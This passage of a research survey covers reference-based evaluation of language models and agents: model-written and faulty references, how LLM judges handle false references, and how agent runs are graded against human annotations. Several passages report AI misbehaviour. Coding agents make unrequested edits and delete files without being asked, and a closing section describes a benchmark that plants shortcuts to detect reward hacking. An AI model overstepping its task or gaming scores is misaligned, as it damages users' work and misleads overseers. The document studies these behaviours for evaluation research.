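| Text from data | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Story endings | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

The human reference helped most for translation, where it usually resembles a good candidate, and did harm for stories, where good endings can have almost nothing in common. Revision avoided that harm, but it was only slightly better than using no reference for stories and no better for text generated from data.

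Zhang and colleagues also tested pairwise grading of answers to general requests. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy was 74.9% without a reference, 76.4% with GPT-4's own answer as the reference, and 78.1% with a revised candidate. The extra computing time doesn't explain the gain, since a majority vote over three reference-free verdicts was less accurate on every dataset. On LLMBar, where one answer is usually the right one, accuracy was slightly higher with GPT-4's own answer than with a revised candidate (79.9% against 79.0%).

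A revision contains only what the reviser knows. If the reviser misses a wrong date, the date stays in the reference and appears to confirm the candidate. Self-written references had the same weakness on questions that the judge couldn't answer. When the judge scores candidates separately, revision also gives each candidate a different standard, so a bad candidate can benefit if the reviser changes too little.

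For WMT26, Kanojia and colleagues built fixed references to use for every system. These covered 16 language pairs, including the ten without a human reference. Seven models with various prompts produced up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents, and reference-free metrics helped to choose one for each document. An LLM then repaired a few of the weakest of these.

The first version of the selector chose 154 documents that a language-identification program flagged as in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in Indonesian, but most of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The metrics had rated them above correct translations. Choosing the most typical candidate instead still left 87 flagged documents, because several models had made the same mistake. Subtracting a penalty that grew with the program's confidence in the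 wrong language reduced the number to zero.

Later human scores showed that the selector still made poor choices among translations in the right language. Where it had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the references scored within 2.1 points of six of the strongest systems in the contest, on a scale of 0 to 100. Where it had kept one from an open translation model, they were 14 to 17 points behind, and about 24 points behind on speech. Gemini's own entry averaged 82.8 points on the first group of texts and 82.5 on the second, so the second group was no harder.

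Even so, the references ranked systems well. On 1,363 passages that people had also translated from scratch, chrF's ranking of 30 systems had a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking using the model-written references and 0.82 using the human ones. But this tests only one metric, and only on language pairs that have human references. Nobody has made the same comparison for the ten pairs that most need a substitute.

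A ranking can also be good overall and still favour one system. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF against these references but came eighth in the human evaluation. It had written 23% of those references, so some of its lead probably comes from being scored against its own output.

### What applies to agents

None of these experiments tested agents, but the rules for combining references directly affect annotations. Suppose a customer receives a broken kettle, and the shop may refund or replace it. One annotator writes "refund" and another "replacement".

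Averaging over the two annotations gives half marks to an agent that correctly issues a refund. Pooling them gives full marks to an agent that issues the refund and also sends a new kettle, much as BLEU rewarded the spliced sentence. The right rule is to take the maximum over complete outcomes, so that a run passes if the final records match either annotation in full.

This rule makes false rejections less likely, but each added annotation is another chance to accept a bad outcome. If 3% of annotations describe an outcome that the shop's rules forbid, and the errors are independent, a list of five has a 14% chance of containing at least one forbidden outcome. Someone should therefore check each annotation against the rules before adding it.

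It is unclear whether five or seven references would be enough for an agent task. Those numbers reflect how much people vary in how they word translations and which facts they choose for summaries. An agent task may have one permitted outcome or dozens, and several annotators can overlook the same outcome.

Weighting criteria by how many annotators mention them is also untested, and it could give essential criteria too little weight. Only one annotator in five might write "verify the customer's identity" because the others consider it obvious, but a run that skips this step should fail even if it does everything else well.

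Revising an agent's run to create a reference for it would be harder than revising a story. A reviser can change one sentence of a story and keep the rest, but changing a tool call may change what the tool returns and invalidate the later steps. The reviser would then need to rerun the task from that point or guess what the tools would have returned.

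## What does a judge do when the reference is wrong?

References can be wrong because people make mistakes when they write them or because facts change afterwards. A judge that follows a wrong reference rejects correct candidates and accepts any that repeat the mistake. If the judge instead overrules the reference whenever it disagrees, it can avoid these errors, but it loses the benefit of references that are right.

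### How often references contain errors

In many WMT contests, annotators grade the human reference along with the machine translations. Under one protocol, they mark every error, with 1 point off for a minor error and 5 for a major one. For *REBEAL*, a benchmark of how metrics respond to faulty references, Kim and colleagues collected these annotations for nine contests between 2022 and 2024, each covering one language pair. The share of reference segments with at least one error ranged from 19% (English to Spanish, 2024) to 87% (Chinese to English, 2023), with a median of about 40%.

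The references don't explain all of this spread. The two contests with the highest shares also had the most errors in the machine translations, so their annotators may have been stricter. Many of the errors in the references are too small to change a verdict. The Spanish reference lost 0.55 points per segment on average, about half a minor error. Typos and similar slips occurred about 143 times per 1,000 segments in a typical contest, but annotators rated only 1% of them as major. Content that the source doesn't support was rarer, at about 22 per 1,000 segments, but half of those errors were major.

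Machine translation has caught up with human references. The human reference ranked first in five of the six contests from 2022 and 2023, but no reference came first in 2024. That year the reference ranked second from Japanese to Chinese and eighth from English to Spanish, and the two references from English to German ranked sixth and ninth. If the best candidate is better than the reference, some of the differences between them are improvements, and a judge that penalises every difference will penalise those too.

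This problem also occurs outside translation, as the flawed MT-Bench references showed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Later benchmarks had copied these errors unchanged, sometimes into many variants of the same question.

### Translation metrics with damaged references

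Kim and colleagues also damaged references on purpose. They took 705 English segments with checked translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and introduced one of seven kinds of error at a time. They then scored the same candidate against the clean reference and the damaged one. Their main measure is

violation rate = segments where the candidate scores higher with the damaged reference ÷ all segments

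| What is wrong with the reference | chrF | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Fragments left in the source language | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Translation into a third language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighbouring sentence in place of the right one | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names replaced | 98% | 27% | 23% |

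A low violation rate doesn't necessarily mean that a metric grades translations well. Only the reference changes between the two conditions, so a metric that graded only translation quality would give the candidate the same score in both. When the reference is in the wrong language, chrF has a violation rate of 0% because its scores fall by 40 points on average. This drop detects the bad reference, but it also penalizes a candidate whose quality hasn't changed. XCOMET and MetricX-24 look worse on this test, but a correct Spanish reference still expresses the meaning of the source, so it is reasonable for a metric that can process Spanish to lower the score only slightly.

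If every candidate loses about the same number of points, the ranking of systems doesn't change. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems (36 pairs) with clean references and with damaged ones. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most two pairs changed order. References in a third language reversed three or four pairs under XCOMET and MetricX-24. Replaced names reversed six to eight pairs under chrF and one to three under the two neural metrics.

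The results for names are hard to trust. Replacing the names raised chrF scores by 43 points out of 100 on average, although it should normally remove matching characters and lower the score, unless the candidate happens to contain the new name. An example in the paper's appendix suggests what went wrong. The source, "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours", contains no name. The clean reference is *Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden*, and the version with a replaced name is *Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden*, so almost the whole sentence has changed. The second version probably comes from another translation that began *Voll aufgeladen* ("fully charged"), in which the name-detection program mistook *Voll* for a name.

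If many of the damaged references came from a different translation, chrF may have risen because that translation was closer to the candidates. chrF rose by 49 points in the segments with the fewest names to replace and by 33 in those with the most, which fits this explanation. If the new names had caused the rise, it should have been larger in the segments with more names to replace.

The same flaw may affect the paper's other findings on names. Kim and colleagues report that XCOMET misses a single wrong name in 38% of segments and MetricX-24 in 30%. If correct, these figures would be important, because 87% of the real reference segments with a name error contain exactly one such error. For now, we don't know how often the metrics miss a wrong name when the rest of the reference stays the same.

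Kim and colleagues also tested references with naturally occurring errors. The 2024 English-to-German contest has two human references, so they scored one as a candidate against the other, using the 288 segments where the candidate had no annotated error. chrF averaged 59.9 where the reference was also clean and 52.2 where it was flawed. But CometKiwi, which doesn't use the reference, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895, so the two groups of segments must differ in other ways. The paper also reports that chrF's correlation with human scores became negative where the reference was flawed. This is hard to interpret because a candidate without annotated errors should have the same human score on every segment, so there would be no variation for chrF to correlate with.

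### LLM judges with a false answer

A wrong reference may contradict what an LLM judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in this situation, using four sets of factual questions. One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The true reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A *random swap* replaces it with an answer of the same type from another question, here Joyce John II, who wasn't a footballer. A *plausible swap* replaces it with a believable wrong answer from GPT-5, here the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

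Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one, and each judge graded both candidates with each reference. Lee and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it agrees with the reference in the prompt, even when that reference is false. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 37 points with a randomly swapped reference, and GPT-5's fell by 3. The table breaks down the judges' verdicts with the false reference.

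| Judge | Fall in accuracy (points) | Rejects the true answer | Accepts the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 92% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 74% | 54% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 89% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 92% | 50% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 84% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 93% | 99% |

When the reference is false, GPT-4o rejects the true answer in 92% of cases, so it does not simply ignore the reference. It also rejects most false answers that match the reference. It behaves as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. GPT-5 mostly checks only whether the answer agrees with the reference.

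The gap depends on the questions and on how absurd the false reference is. With random swaps, GPT-4o lost 49 points on SciQ, a set of school science questions, and 27 on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works. With plausible swaps, it lost 22 points on SciQ and 11 on PopQA. Mistakes in real references are usually plausible, so the smaller figures are probably closer to the loss in practice.

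Lee and colleagues treat every departure from the reference as a failure. They argue that a judge's task is to apply the standard in the prompt, and that its own knowledge may be out of date or not apply to the region in question. This is right for a company's private rules, for a test that deliberately uses invented facts, and for a question about who holds an office today if the judge's training data end before the last election.

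But in this experiment the original answers are true, at least as far as the datasets are correct, so every verdict that Lee and colleagues count as correct under a false reference is factually wrong. With random swaps on NQ-Open, they scored GPT-5 as 96% accurate and GPT-4o as 59%. Measured against the true answers, those figures become 4% and 41%. A developer who wants to know whether a model answers questions correctly would therefore prefer GPT-4o as the judge in this case.

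A less artificial case comes from *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed with the reference in only one of 30 verdicts checked by hand. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference named the actress who plays the girl in the 2003 film. That fact is correct, but most people would take the question to ask what the two children are called. The candidate answered that question, explaining that the children have no names, and the judge accepted it. The paper counts this as an error but acknowledges that the answer is hard to fault.

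### False solutions in physics marking

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite failure. Five models marked 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to school and textbook physics questions. People had given 57% of these answers full marks. The models marked the answers first with no solution, then with the correct solution, then with a false one. To make the false solutions, another model made a visible change to the correct ones, such as flipping a sign or multiplying the main number by two or ten.

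The table shows the average difference between the model's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. The last column is a calculation from those results. It gives the share of solutions that could be false before providing solutions becomes worse on average than providing none:

break-even share = (error with none − error with correct) ÷ (error with false − error with correct)

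| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 4% |

A false solution harmed grading much more than a correct one helped. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the average error was between 0.04 and 0.12 with a correct solution or none, and between 0.29 and 0.60 with a false one. On five questions worth more than one mark, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer.

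These break-even shares are rough. The human markers could see the correct solution, which probably makes correct solutions look somewhat more helpful than they are. The prompts also differed. Without a solution, the models had to assess scientific correctness, but with one they had to compare the answer with it and "be strict about what earns credit". Some of the harm may come from the stricter instructions. The comparison between correct and false solutions is cleaner because both used the same prompt.

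The models did not follow the false solutions completely. Even the worst-affected model awarded correct answers about 40% of the available marks on average, and the models still ranked answers fairly well. The rank correlation between Claude's marks and the human marks fell from 0.885 with correct solutions to 0.719 with false ones. The models must have used some of their own knowledge of physics.

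### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on their own knowledge, while Yeadon and colleagues conclude that judges defer too much to the reference. But the two studies mostly measured different cases. The physics answers in Yeadon and colleagues' study came from earlier work, so they would match a false solution only by coincidence. The study therefore mainly tested whether a false reference makes a judge reject correct answers. Both groups found that it often does, and in Lee and colleagues' data GPT-4o rejects the correct answer 92% of the time and GPT-5 93%. The large differences between judges appear when a candidate repeats the false reference, which hardly ever happened in the physics test.

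A judge's prior knowledge clearly affects how well it follows a wrong reference. Lee and colleagues took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The gap in accuracy almost disappeared, so judges can follow an unusual reference when it matches their own answer. The gap was larger when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. A judge's prior knowledge of Elizabeth II is presumably firmer than its knowledge of an actor who rarely appears in its training data, and more likely to include the fact that she was never a goalkeeper.

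Larger models don't necessarily follow a wrong reference more closely. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 lost 30 points of accuracy, and the 7-billion version lost 24. Models trained to reason before answering followed the reference much more closely, as the table shows for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every set of questions, so Lee and colleagues' claim that all their judges suffer substantial falls in accuracy is too broad.

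Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step had mixed effects. It increased GPT-4o's fall with random swaps on three of the four sets (from 49 to 66 points on SciQ) but reduced it with plausible swaps on all four. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the false reference was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the right answer was Shere Khan, and that the candidate was therefore wrong. Writing out the reasoning may help a model detect an absurd reference more than a plausible one, which is less obviously wrong.

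In the physics study, step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek V3.2's error with false solutions from 0.369 to 0.253. It also reduced the error when the model had a correct solution or none, so part of the gain is better marking in general. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an error of 0.391 with false solutions, slightly worse than the ordinary model, although it was much better than the ordinary model when neither had a solution. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model may use its reasoning to compare answers with the solution in more detail instead of checking them independently. The experiment doesn't test this, but their explanation fits Lee and colleagues' study, where reasoning models followed the references they were given.

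Instructions also make a limited difference. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only the reference and disregard its own knowledge, its drop on NQ-Open shrank from 37 to 23 points. Showing it examples of verdicts that followed false references reduced the drop only to 33. Neither study tried the opposite instruction, to check the reference first and report it if it seems wrong.

### When should a judge follow the reference?

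A simple model gives a rule of thumb. Let e be the share of references that are wrong and s, as before, the share of items that the judge can solve, and assume that the two are independent. When the judge and the reference conflict and one of them is right,

reference right, judge wrong: (1 − e) × (1 − s)

reference wrong, judge right: e × s

The first is larger whenever 1 − s is larger than e, so a judge should follow the reference if the judge makes mistakes more often than the people who wrote the references.

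Suppose 5% of references are wrong, and the judge's errors are independent of errors in the references. If the judge knows 70% of the answers, only the reference is right on 28.5% of items and only the judge is right on 3.5%, so following the reference is right in 89% of these conflicts. If the judge knows 98% of the answers, those shares become 1.9% and 4.9%, and following the reference is wrong in 72% of the conflicts. As judges learn more, errors in a fixed set of references will therefore cause a growing share of the disagreements. Independence is unlikely to hold exactly, because difficult items cause more errors in both judges and references. A judge should still follow the reference when the answer isn't in its training data, however much else it knows.

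The same reasoning suggests that a more obedient judge passes on more of the reference's errors. This is an inference, because no experiment has varied one judge's obedience and measured its accuracy on naturally wrong references. Suppose 50 items have wrong references, and 40 of the candidate answers are correct while 10 repeat the reference's mistake. At the rates Lee and colleagues measured for plausible swaps on NQ-Open, GPT-5 would give 49 wrong verdicts and GPT-4o 46. The difference is small because both judges reject nearly all the correct answers. If all 50 candidates repeated the mistake, GPT-5 would accept all 50 and GPT-4o about 36. Obedience therefore matters most when candidates share the reference's errors, for instance because both rely on the same outdated web page.

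A judge's gain from correct references doesn't necessarily match its loss from false ones. In the physics test, Claude gained slightly more than GPT-5.2 from correct solutions and lost only about half as much from false ones. Grok gained almost nothing from correct solutions, but false ones badly misled it. Some judges seem to be better than others at telling correct references from false ones, and neither Lee and colleagues' accuracy gap nor a test using only correct references would reveal this.

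### Finding the wrong references

Agreement with a reference is usually better evidence than disagreement. A wrong reference can make a judge accept a wrong candidate only if the candidate contains the same error, but it can make the judge reject every correct candidate. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found this pattern in 624 answers to factual questions. A judge with only the reference answers wrongly accepted 5 candidates and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the list of references was incomplete. On 26 correct answers that the dataset had marked as wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave 0.65 to 0.78.

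Feng and colleagues built a judge, FactForm, on this asymmetry. An answer that matches a reference normally gets full marks, unless the judge finds a false statement about what the question asked. If the answer doesn't match, the judge consults a short note of retrieved facts. A separate step writes the note from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence the search.

The test of FactForm used 400 new answers, which two annotators labelled by looking up the facts themselves, without seeing the references. This makes it a fairer test than those in which the judge and the annotators share a reference. Correct answers lost an average of 0.08 points out of 1, compared with 0.20 under the best judge that had only references. But wrong answers received 0.07 points, up from 0.03. FactForm is therefore a better fit for projects that want to avoid false rejections than for those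 in which a false acceptance would do a lot of harm. It also needs the relevant facts to be in a public encyclopedia.

Another approach is to grade each candidate with and without the reference and see where the verdicts differ. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting both scores for translations. In their tests, the gap between the scores was good at detecting references with untranslated fragments or the wrong sentence (AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88), but no better than chance for replaced names under XCOMET (0.52). The doubts about how they replaced the names apply here too.

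Using several judges with the same reference is less promising. All five models in the physics study gave zero to the same five correct answers, so a vote would have confirmed the error. Disagreement between judges was more informative when they marked without a solution. When Yeadon and colleagues sorted the physics answers by how much the five marks differed, the 20% with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total marking error. A person could check those answers first, along with any on which the judges agree with each other but contradict the reference. Wrong references are most likely to turn up in that second group, although no one has yet measured how many this check would catch.

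## How are agents graded against human annotations, and how far do judges agree with people?

An agent's run is harder to compare with a reference than a short answer is, because the run leaves a record of steps, a changed environment and usually a message to the user. The annotator has to choose which of these the reference will specify, and that choice affects which good runs fail and which bad ones pass.

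Suppose a user asks an agent to email last week's sales sheet to Priya as a PDF. The table shows five ways to annotate this item.

| What the annotation fixes | Annotation | A good run that fails | A bad run that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | Priya's inbox holds the right PDF | The file is too big to attach, so the agent emails a link to it | The agent sends the PDF but also overwrites the original sheet |
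| Sequence of actions | Open the sheet, export it, attach it, send it | The agent uses a single "email as PDF" command | The agent takes all four steps, then sends a customer a copy |
| Intermediate goals | PDF saved; email drafted; email sent | The same single command never saves a PDF | The agent reaches every goal, then deletes the sheet |
| Criteria | Right week; PDF format; sent to Priya | Priya writes that she can't open PDFs, so the agent sends a spreadsheet | The agent meets all three but leaves a copy in a public folder |
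| Core action of an expert's reply | "I've sent Priya the PDF" | The agent asks which of two Priyas the user means | The agent gives the same reply but attached the wrong week |

### End states

Grading an agent by the end state lets it choose its own route, and a program can often check that state without an LLM. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* how well such a program matches people. They collected 931 runs by four agents on simulated Android phones, and two to four people labelled each run as a success or a failure. Of these, 205 come from AndroidWorld, an older benchmark with a program that checks the phone's final state.

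The program agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of the runs. The published percentages correspond to 10 false rejections among 78 successful runs and one false acceptance among 127 failed ones. An LLM judge based on GPT-5-mini, which was given the request and the record of the run but no annotation, made 5 false rejections and 11 false acceptances. The program was much better at catching failed runs but rejected twice as many successful ones.

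Some of those 10 rejections may be labeling errors. The annotators worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, and a screenshot doesn't always show whether the phone saved a change.

### Required steps and intermediate goals

The action matching in τ²-Bench requires particular tool calls. Annotations can also specify what an agent should read. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) gave coding agents small jobs in real software repositories, such as completing a function, moving it to another file or running it. Each job comes with a list of files to read, and an LLM judge flags a run if the agent skips a listed file or opens others unnecessarily.

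When asked to run or test a function, the coding agent Claude Code broke this rule in 73.5% of runs but, by the same judge's verdicts, failed the task itself in only 0.5%. Do and colleagues interpret the high rates across all agents as evidence that agents act before they understand the code. The rates may also be high because the lists are stricter than the tasks require, since an agent can often run a function without reading every file it depends on.

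Grading an agent on intermediate goals allows partial credit, which is useful for long tasks. An agent that fails at the ninth of ten goals has done more than one that fails at the first, but a check of the end state gives both zero. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 goals that an agent has to reach in order. A language model drafted the goals and people corrected them, so they are only partly human references.

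Each goal names an application, so an agent that does the same work with a script instead of the named spreadsheet program may get no credit. A goal also counts as reached if any step completed it, even if the agent later undid the result. The goals also don't cover what else the agent did. Claude Opus 5 completed all the goals but sometimes took more than 50 steps that served none of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues could see this only because their LLM judge also identifies which goal each step serves.

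### Criteria

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria to grade phone assistants on requests that leave out details. If the user asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in the user's past activity but has to ask about the time and party size. One criterion checks that a reservation exists, and others check that the restaurant, time and party size are right.

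The judge receives the intended values, which the agent never sees. The judge is instructed to apply each criterion literally, even where the user's request seems to require more or less. Coding agents drafted the tasks, and people then revised the criteria and carried out each task on the simulated phone to check that it was possible.

A lucky guess can meet such a criterion. The reviewers therefore tried to choose intended values that differ from the app's default settings, and a separate measure tracks what the agent asked. Some guesses still seem to have passed. The model Kimi K3 asked for 16% of the details that only the user could supply, but it met 39% of the criteria that depend on them. The two averages are calculated differently, but by a rough count at least 15 of those 39 percentage points came from values the agent had not asked for.

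Criteria can also cover the process. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from *skills*, which are written instructions for a type of work. An agent did each task twice, once with the skill and once without, and a model drafted criteria from the differences between the two runs. Two experts then split, removed or reworded the draft criteria.

Some criteria describe the result, such as the format of a report. Others require the agent to follow the skill's phases in order or to verify its work. An agent that gets the same result in a different way can fail these process criteria. Claude Opus 4.8, which had access to the skills, met all the result criteria on 40.9% of the 842 tasks but all the process criteria on only 27.7%.

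The gap doesn't measure how many valid routes the criteria excluded, because some required steps prevent real mistakes. In an audit of 840 process criteria, two experts gave average ratings of 4.44 and 4.49 out of 5 for three qualities combined, including independence from a particular implementation. Most of the criteria therefore seem reasonable, but a minority could still be too specific despite the high averages.

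### The core action of an expert's reply

The customer-support system SkillForge, introduced in the first section, uses a reply that an expert actually sent as its reference. Each item is one turn in a support ticket, where the agent reads the conversation so far and writes the next reply. The judge compares the agent's questions and solution with the core action of the expert's reply, but also accepts a different solution if it fits the ticket's final resolution. It rates the agent's reply as consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. A partially consistent reply misses some details but doesn't contradict the expert.

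Liu and colleagues report a strict score, which counts only consistent replies, and a lenient one, which also counts partially consistent replies. In one of their five support areas, the same agent scored 43.4% on the strict measure and 55.3% on the lenient one.

Accepting other solutions reduces false rejections but doesn't eliminate them. If the ticket ended with the customer restoring a backup, the judge can't confirm from the ticket that a quicker repair would also have worked, so it may reject a reply that recommends the repair.

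An agent can also use its tools badly and still give a reply that matches the expert's. SkillForge has a component that looks for wrong tool calls, but it analyses only cases that the judge has already marked as failures, so it misses bad calls behind matching replies.

### Tests written for a human code fix

Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench take a reported bug from a public repository, along with a programmer's fix and the tests for that fix. The agent gets the bug report and the code, and succeeds if its fix passes the tests. These tests are a human reference for one item. People wrote them with one solution in mind, and the benchmark uses them to grade every candidate.

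Suppose a bug report says that a function for calculating an average crashes when the list is empty. The programmer makes the function return 0, and the test checks for 0. An agent that makes it return "no value" also stops the crash, arguably in a better way, but its fix fails the test. The test requires one particular choice where the bug report left it open, just as a judge does when it accepts only the exact wording of a reference translation.

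Bad fixes can also pass the tests. If an agent's version returns 0 for every list with fewer than two numbers, it gives the wrong average for a list containing just the number 5. It will still pass if the tests use only an empty list and lists of two or more numbers.

A reviewer can find unfair tests by comparing each test's requirements with those in the report. Where a test requires more, the reviewer can loosen it or add the missing requirement to the report. Tests that are too weak are harder to find this way, because the reviewer has to think of mistakes that the tests don't cover.

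Even a fair test of the repaired function may miss damage elsewhere, so Do and colleagues measure that damage by comparing the repository before and after the run. In jobs that involved deleting a file or moving a function to another file, Claude Code failed in only 2% of runs, according to the LLM judge. But it made unrequested changes inside functions in 30% of runs and deleted files without being asked in 12%.

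Exact comparison makes sense here because moving a function shouldn't change its contents. When the task is to write a function, Do and colleagues compare only the description above the code, because correct code can take many forms. Exact comparison can still exaggerate the harm, because it counts a reworded comment the same as a broken line of code.

### How closely judges match people

The table compares judges' verdicts with human labels. In all but one of these studies, the judge had an annotation.

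| Study | Sample and human labels | What the judge saw besides the run | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | 100 runs, one annotator per run | Criteria, user profile, intended values | 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89); 97.0% of runs (kappa 0.94) |
| Li and colleagues | 941 verdicts on one agent's work on 50 tasks | Criteria | 96% of verdicts (kappa 0.90 to 0.91) |
| Liu and colleagues | A sample of replies, two experts per reply | Expert's reply and how the ticket ended | Over 90% of replies |
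| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Runs on 305 tasks, with labels for every step | Intermediate goals | 94% on whether the agent reached each goal; much lower on other labels |
| Do and colleagues | 200 random runs, majority of three annotators | Requirements, including a list of files to read | 96.5% on files read; 72.0% on whether the agent did the job |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | 931 runs, two to four annotators per run | The request only | 76% to 91% of runs, depending on the judge |

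The figures for grading phone agents without an annotation come from 30 combinations of six grading methods and five models. One method comes from AgentRewardBench, an earlier benchmark of LLM judges with 1,302 runs by web agents. With this method, the judge separately assesses success, side effects, unnecessary actions and repeated loops. On the phone runs, its verdicts on success were right 83% to 89% of the time, compared with 85% to 91% for a simple prompt with up to 48 screenshots.

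About half of the phone runs were successful, so chance agreement is near 50%, and the range of 76% to 91% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.53 to 0.82. Two people agreed on 88.4% of these runs before discussing their differences. The best judge without an annotation therefore matched the final labels about as well as the two people matched each other. Its kappa was not far below those of the judges that had criteria.

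Agreement also depends on whether it is measured per criterion or per run. Ning and colleagues' judge made errors on 4.3% of the criteria, and each task has about five. If the errors were independent, the judge would wrongly fail about a fifth of fully successful runs. But the judge and the annotator disagreed on the overall result of only 3% of runs. The errors probably occurred mostly in runs that had already failed another criterion, so they didn't change the result.

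### Why the figures differ

The study by Do and colleagues offers the best comparison between specific and broad questions, because the same judges graded the same 200 runs on both. Gemini 3 Flash matched people on 96.5% of runs when checking which files an agent had read, but on only 72.0% when deciding whether the agent had done the job. Two other models each matched people on 85% of runs for the file question, but on only 68.5% and 70.5% for the job as a whole.

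Do and colleagues attribute this to long logs, since the judge has to follow every action and work out the actions' combined effect. But length alone can't be the reason, because in Li and colleagues' benchmark, Opus 4.8 made about 40 tool calls per task and the judge matched people on 96% of verdicts about its runs. Length probably matters more when the relevant evidence is spread over the whole run than when a few steps are enough to decide the verdict.

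*OSWorld-Pro* supports this explanation. Its judges received complete runs, often with hundreds of screenshots. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a second human annotator. The measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Question about each step | Second person | LLM judge |
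|---|---|---|
| Which goal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that goal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the goal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was almost as good as a person at recognising a completed goal, but far worse at recognising an infeasible one. People labelled the goal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, and the judge did so in only 5.1%. The judge's score of 61.9 on feasibility is weak, because always answering "feasible" would score about 46.

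Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. But two people agreed on feasibility with a kappa of 0.85, so subjectivity can explain only a small part of the gap. Completion usually leaves visible evidence, such as a saved file, but to decide that a goal is impossible, the judge has to know what the software can't do, which the annotation doesn't include.

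Rare labels can make agreement look better than it is. In 200 test runs, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people 93.5% of the time about whether the agent had wasted computing resources. In the main experiment, it flagged this problem in about 6% of runs on average. If the test runs were similar, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people about as often.

Measured agreement also depends on which runs are graded. Out of 931 runs, Wang, Gu and colleagues found 48 that at least four of five existing grading methods judged wrongly when GPT-5-mini did the grading, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL. On a test set made up only of these runs, the same methods would be wrong almost every time. Li and colleagues measured high agreement on runs from a single strong agent, and that agreement might not hold for weaker agents that fail in other ways.

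### Same criteria, different judges

Judges can apply the same written criteria differently. Li and colleagues ran their main judge, GPT-5.5, twice on the same work. The two runs differed from each other on 3.3% of verdicts and from human verdicts on 3.4% and 3.6%. They then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same 50 tasks with the same criteria.

Sonnet 5.5 ranked the three agents in the same order but gave much lower scores. For Opus 4.8 with access to the skills, the average share of result criteria met fell from 82.2% to 78.0%. The share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion fell from 52% to 30%, while people put this share at 54%. Because a task fails if the agent misses even one criterion, a judge that is slightly too strict on each criterion can reject nearly half of the good runs.

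Ning and colleagues didn't have this problem. Their main judge and a second model agreed on 95.9% of criteria and 96.4% of overall results, possibly because many of their criteria name an exact value, such as a party of three. Some of Li and colleagues' criteria require more judgment, such as whether the agent applied a professional concept or only used the right terms.

### Boundaries that depend on a definition

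Some labels depend on what the agent had permission to do, and reasonable people can disagree about that. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build models that predict values in a table and to improve their score on a public test set. Each task contains a planted shortcut that raises this score but doesn't help on hidden data. LLM judges received a short description of the shortcut and the scores on the hidden data. They then decided whether the agent had engaged in *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without doing the task better.

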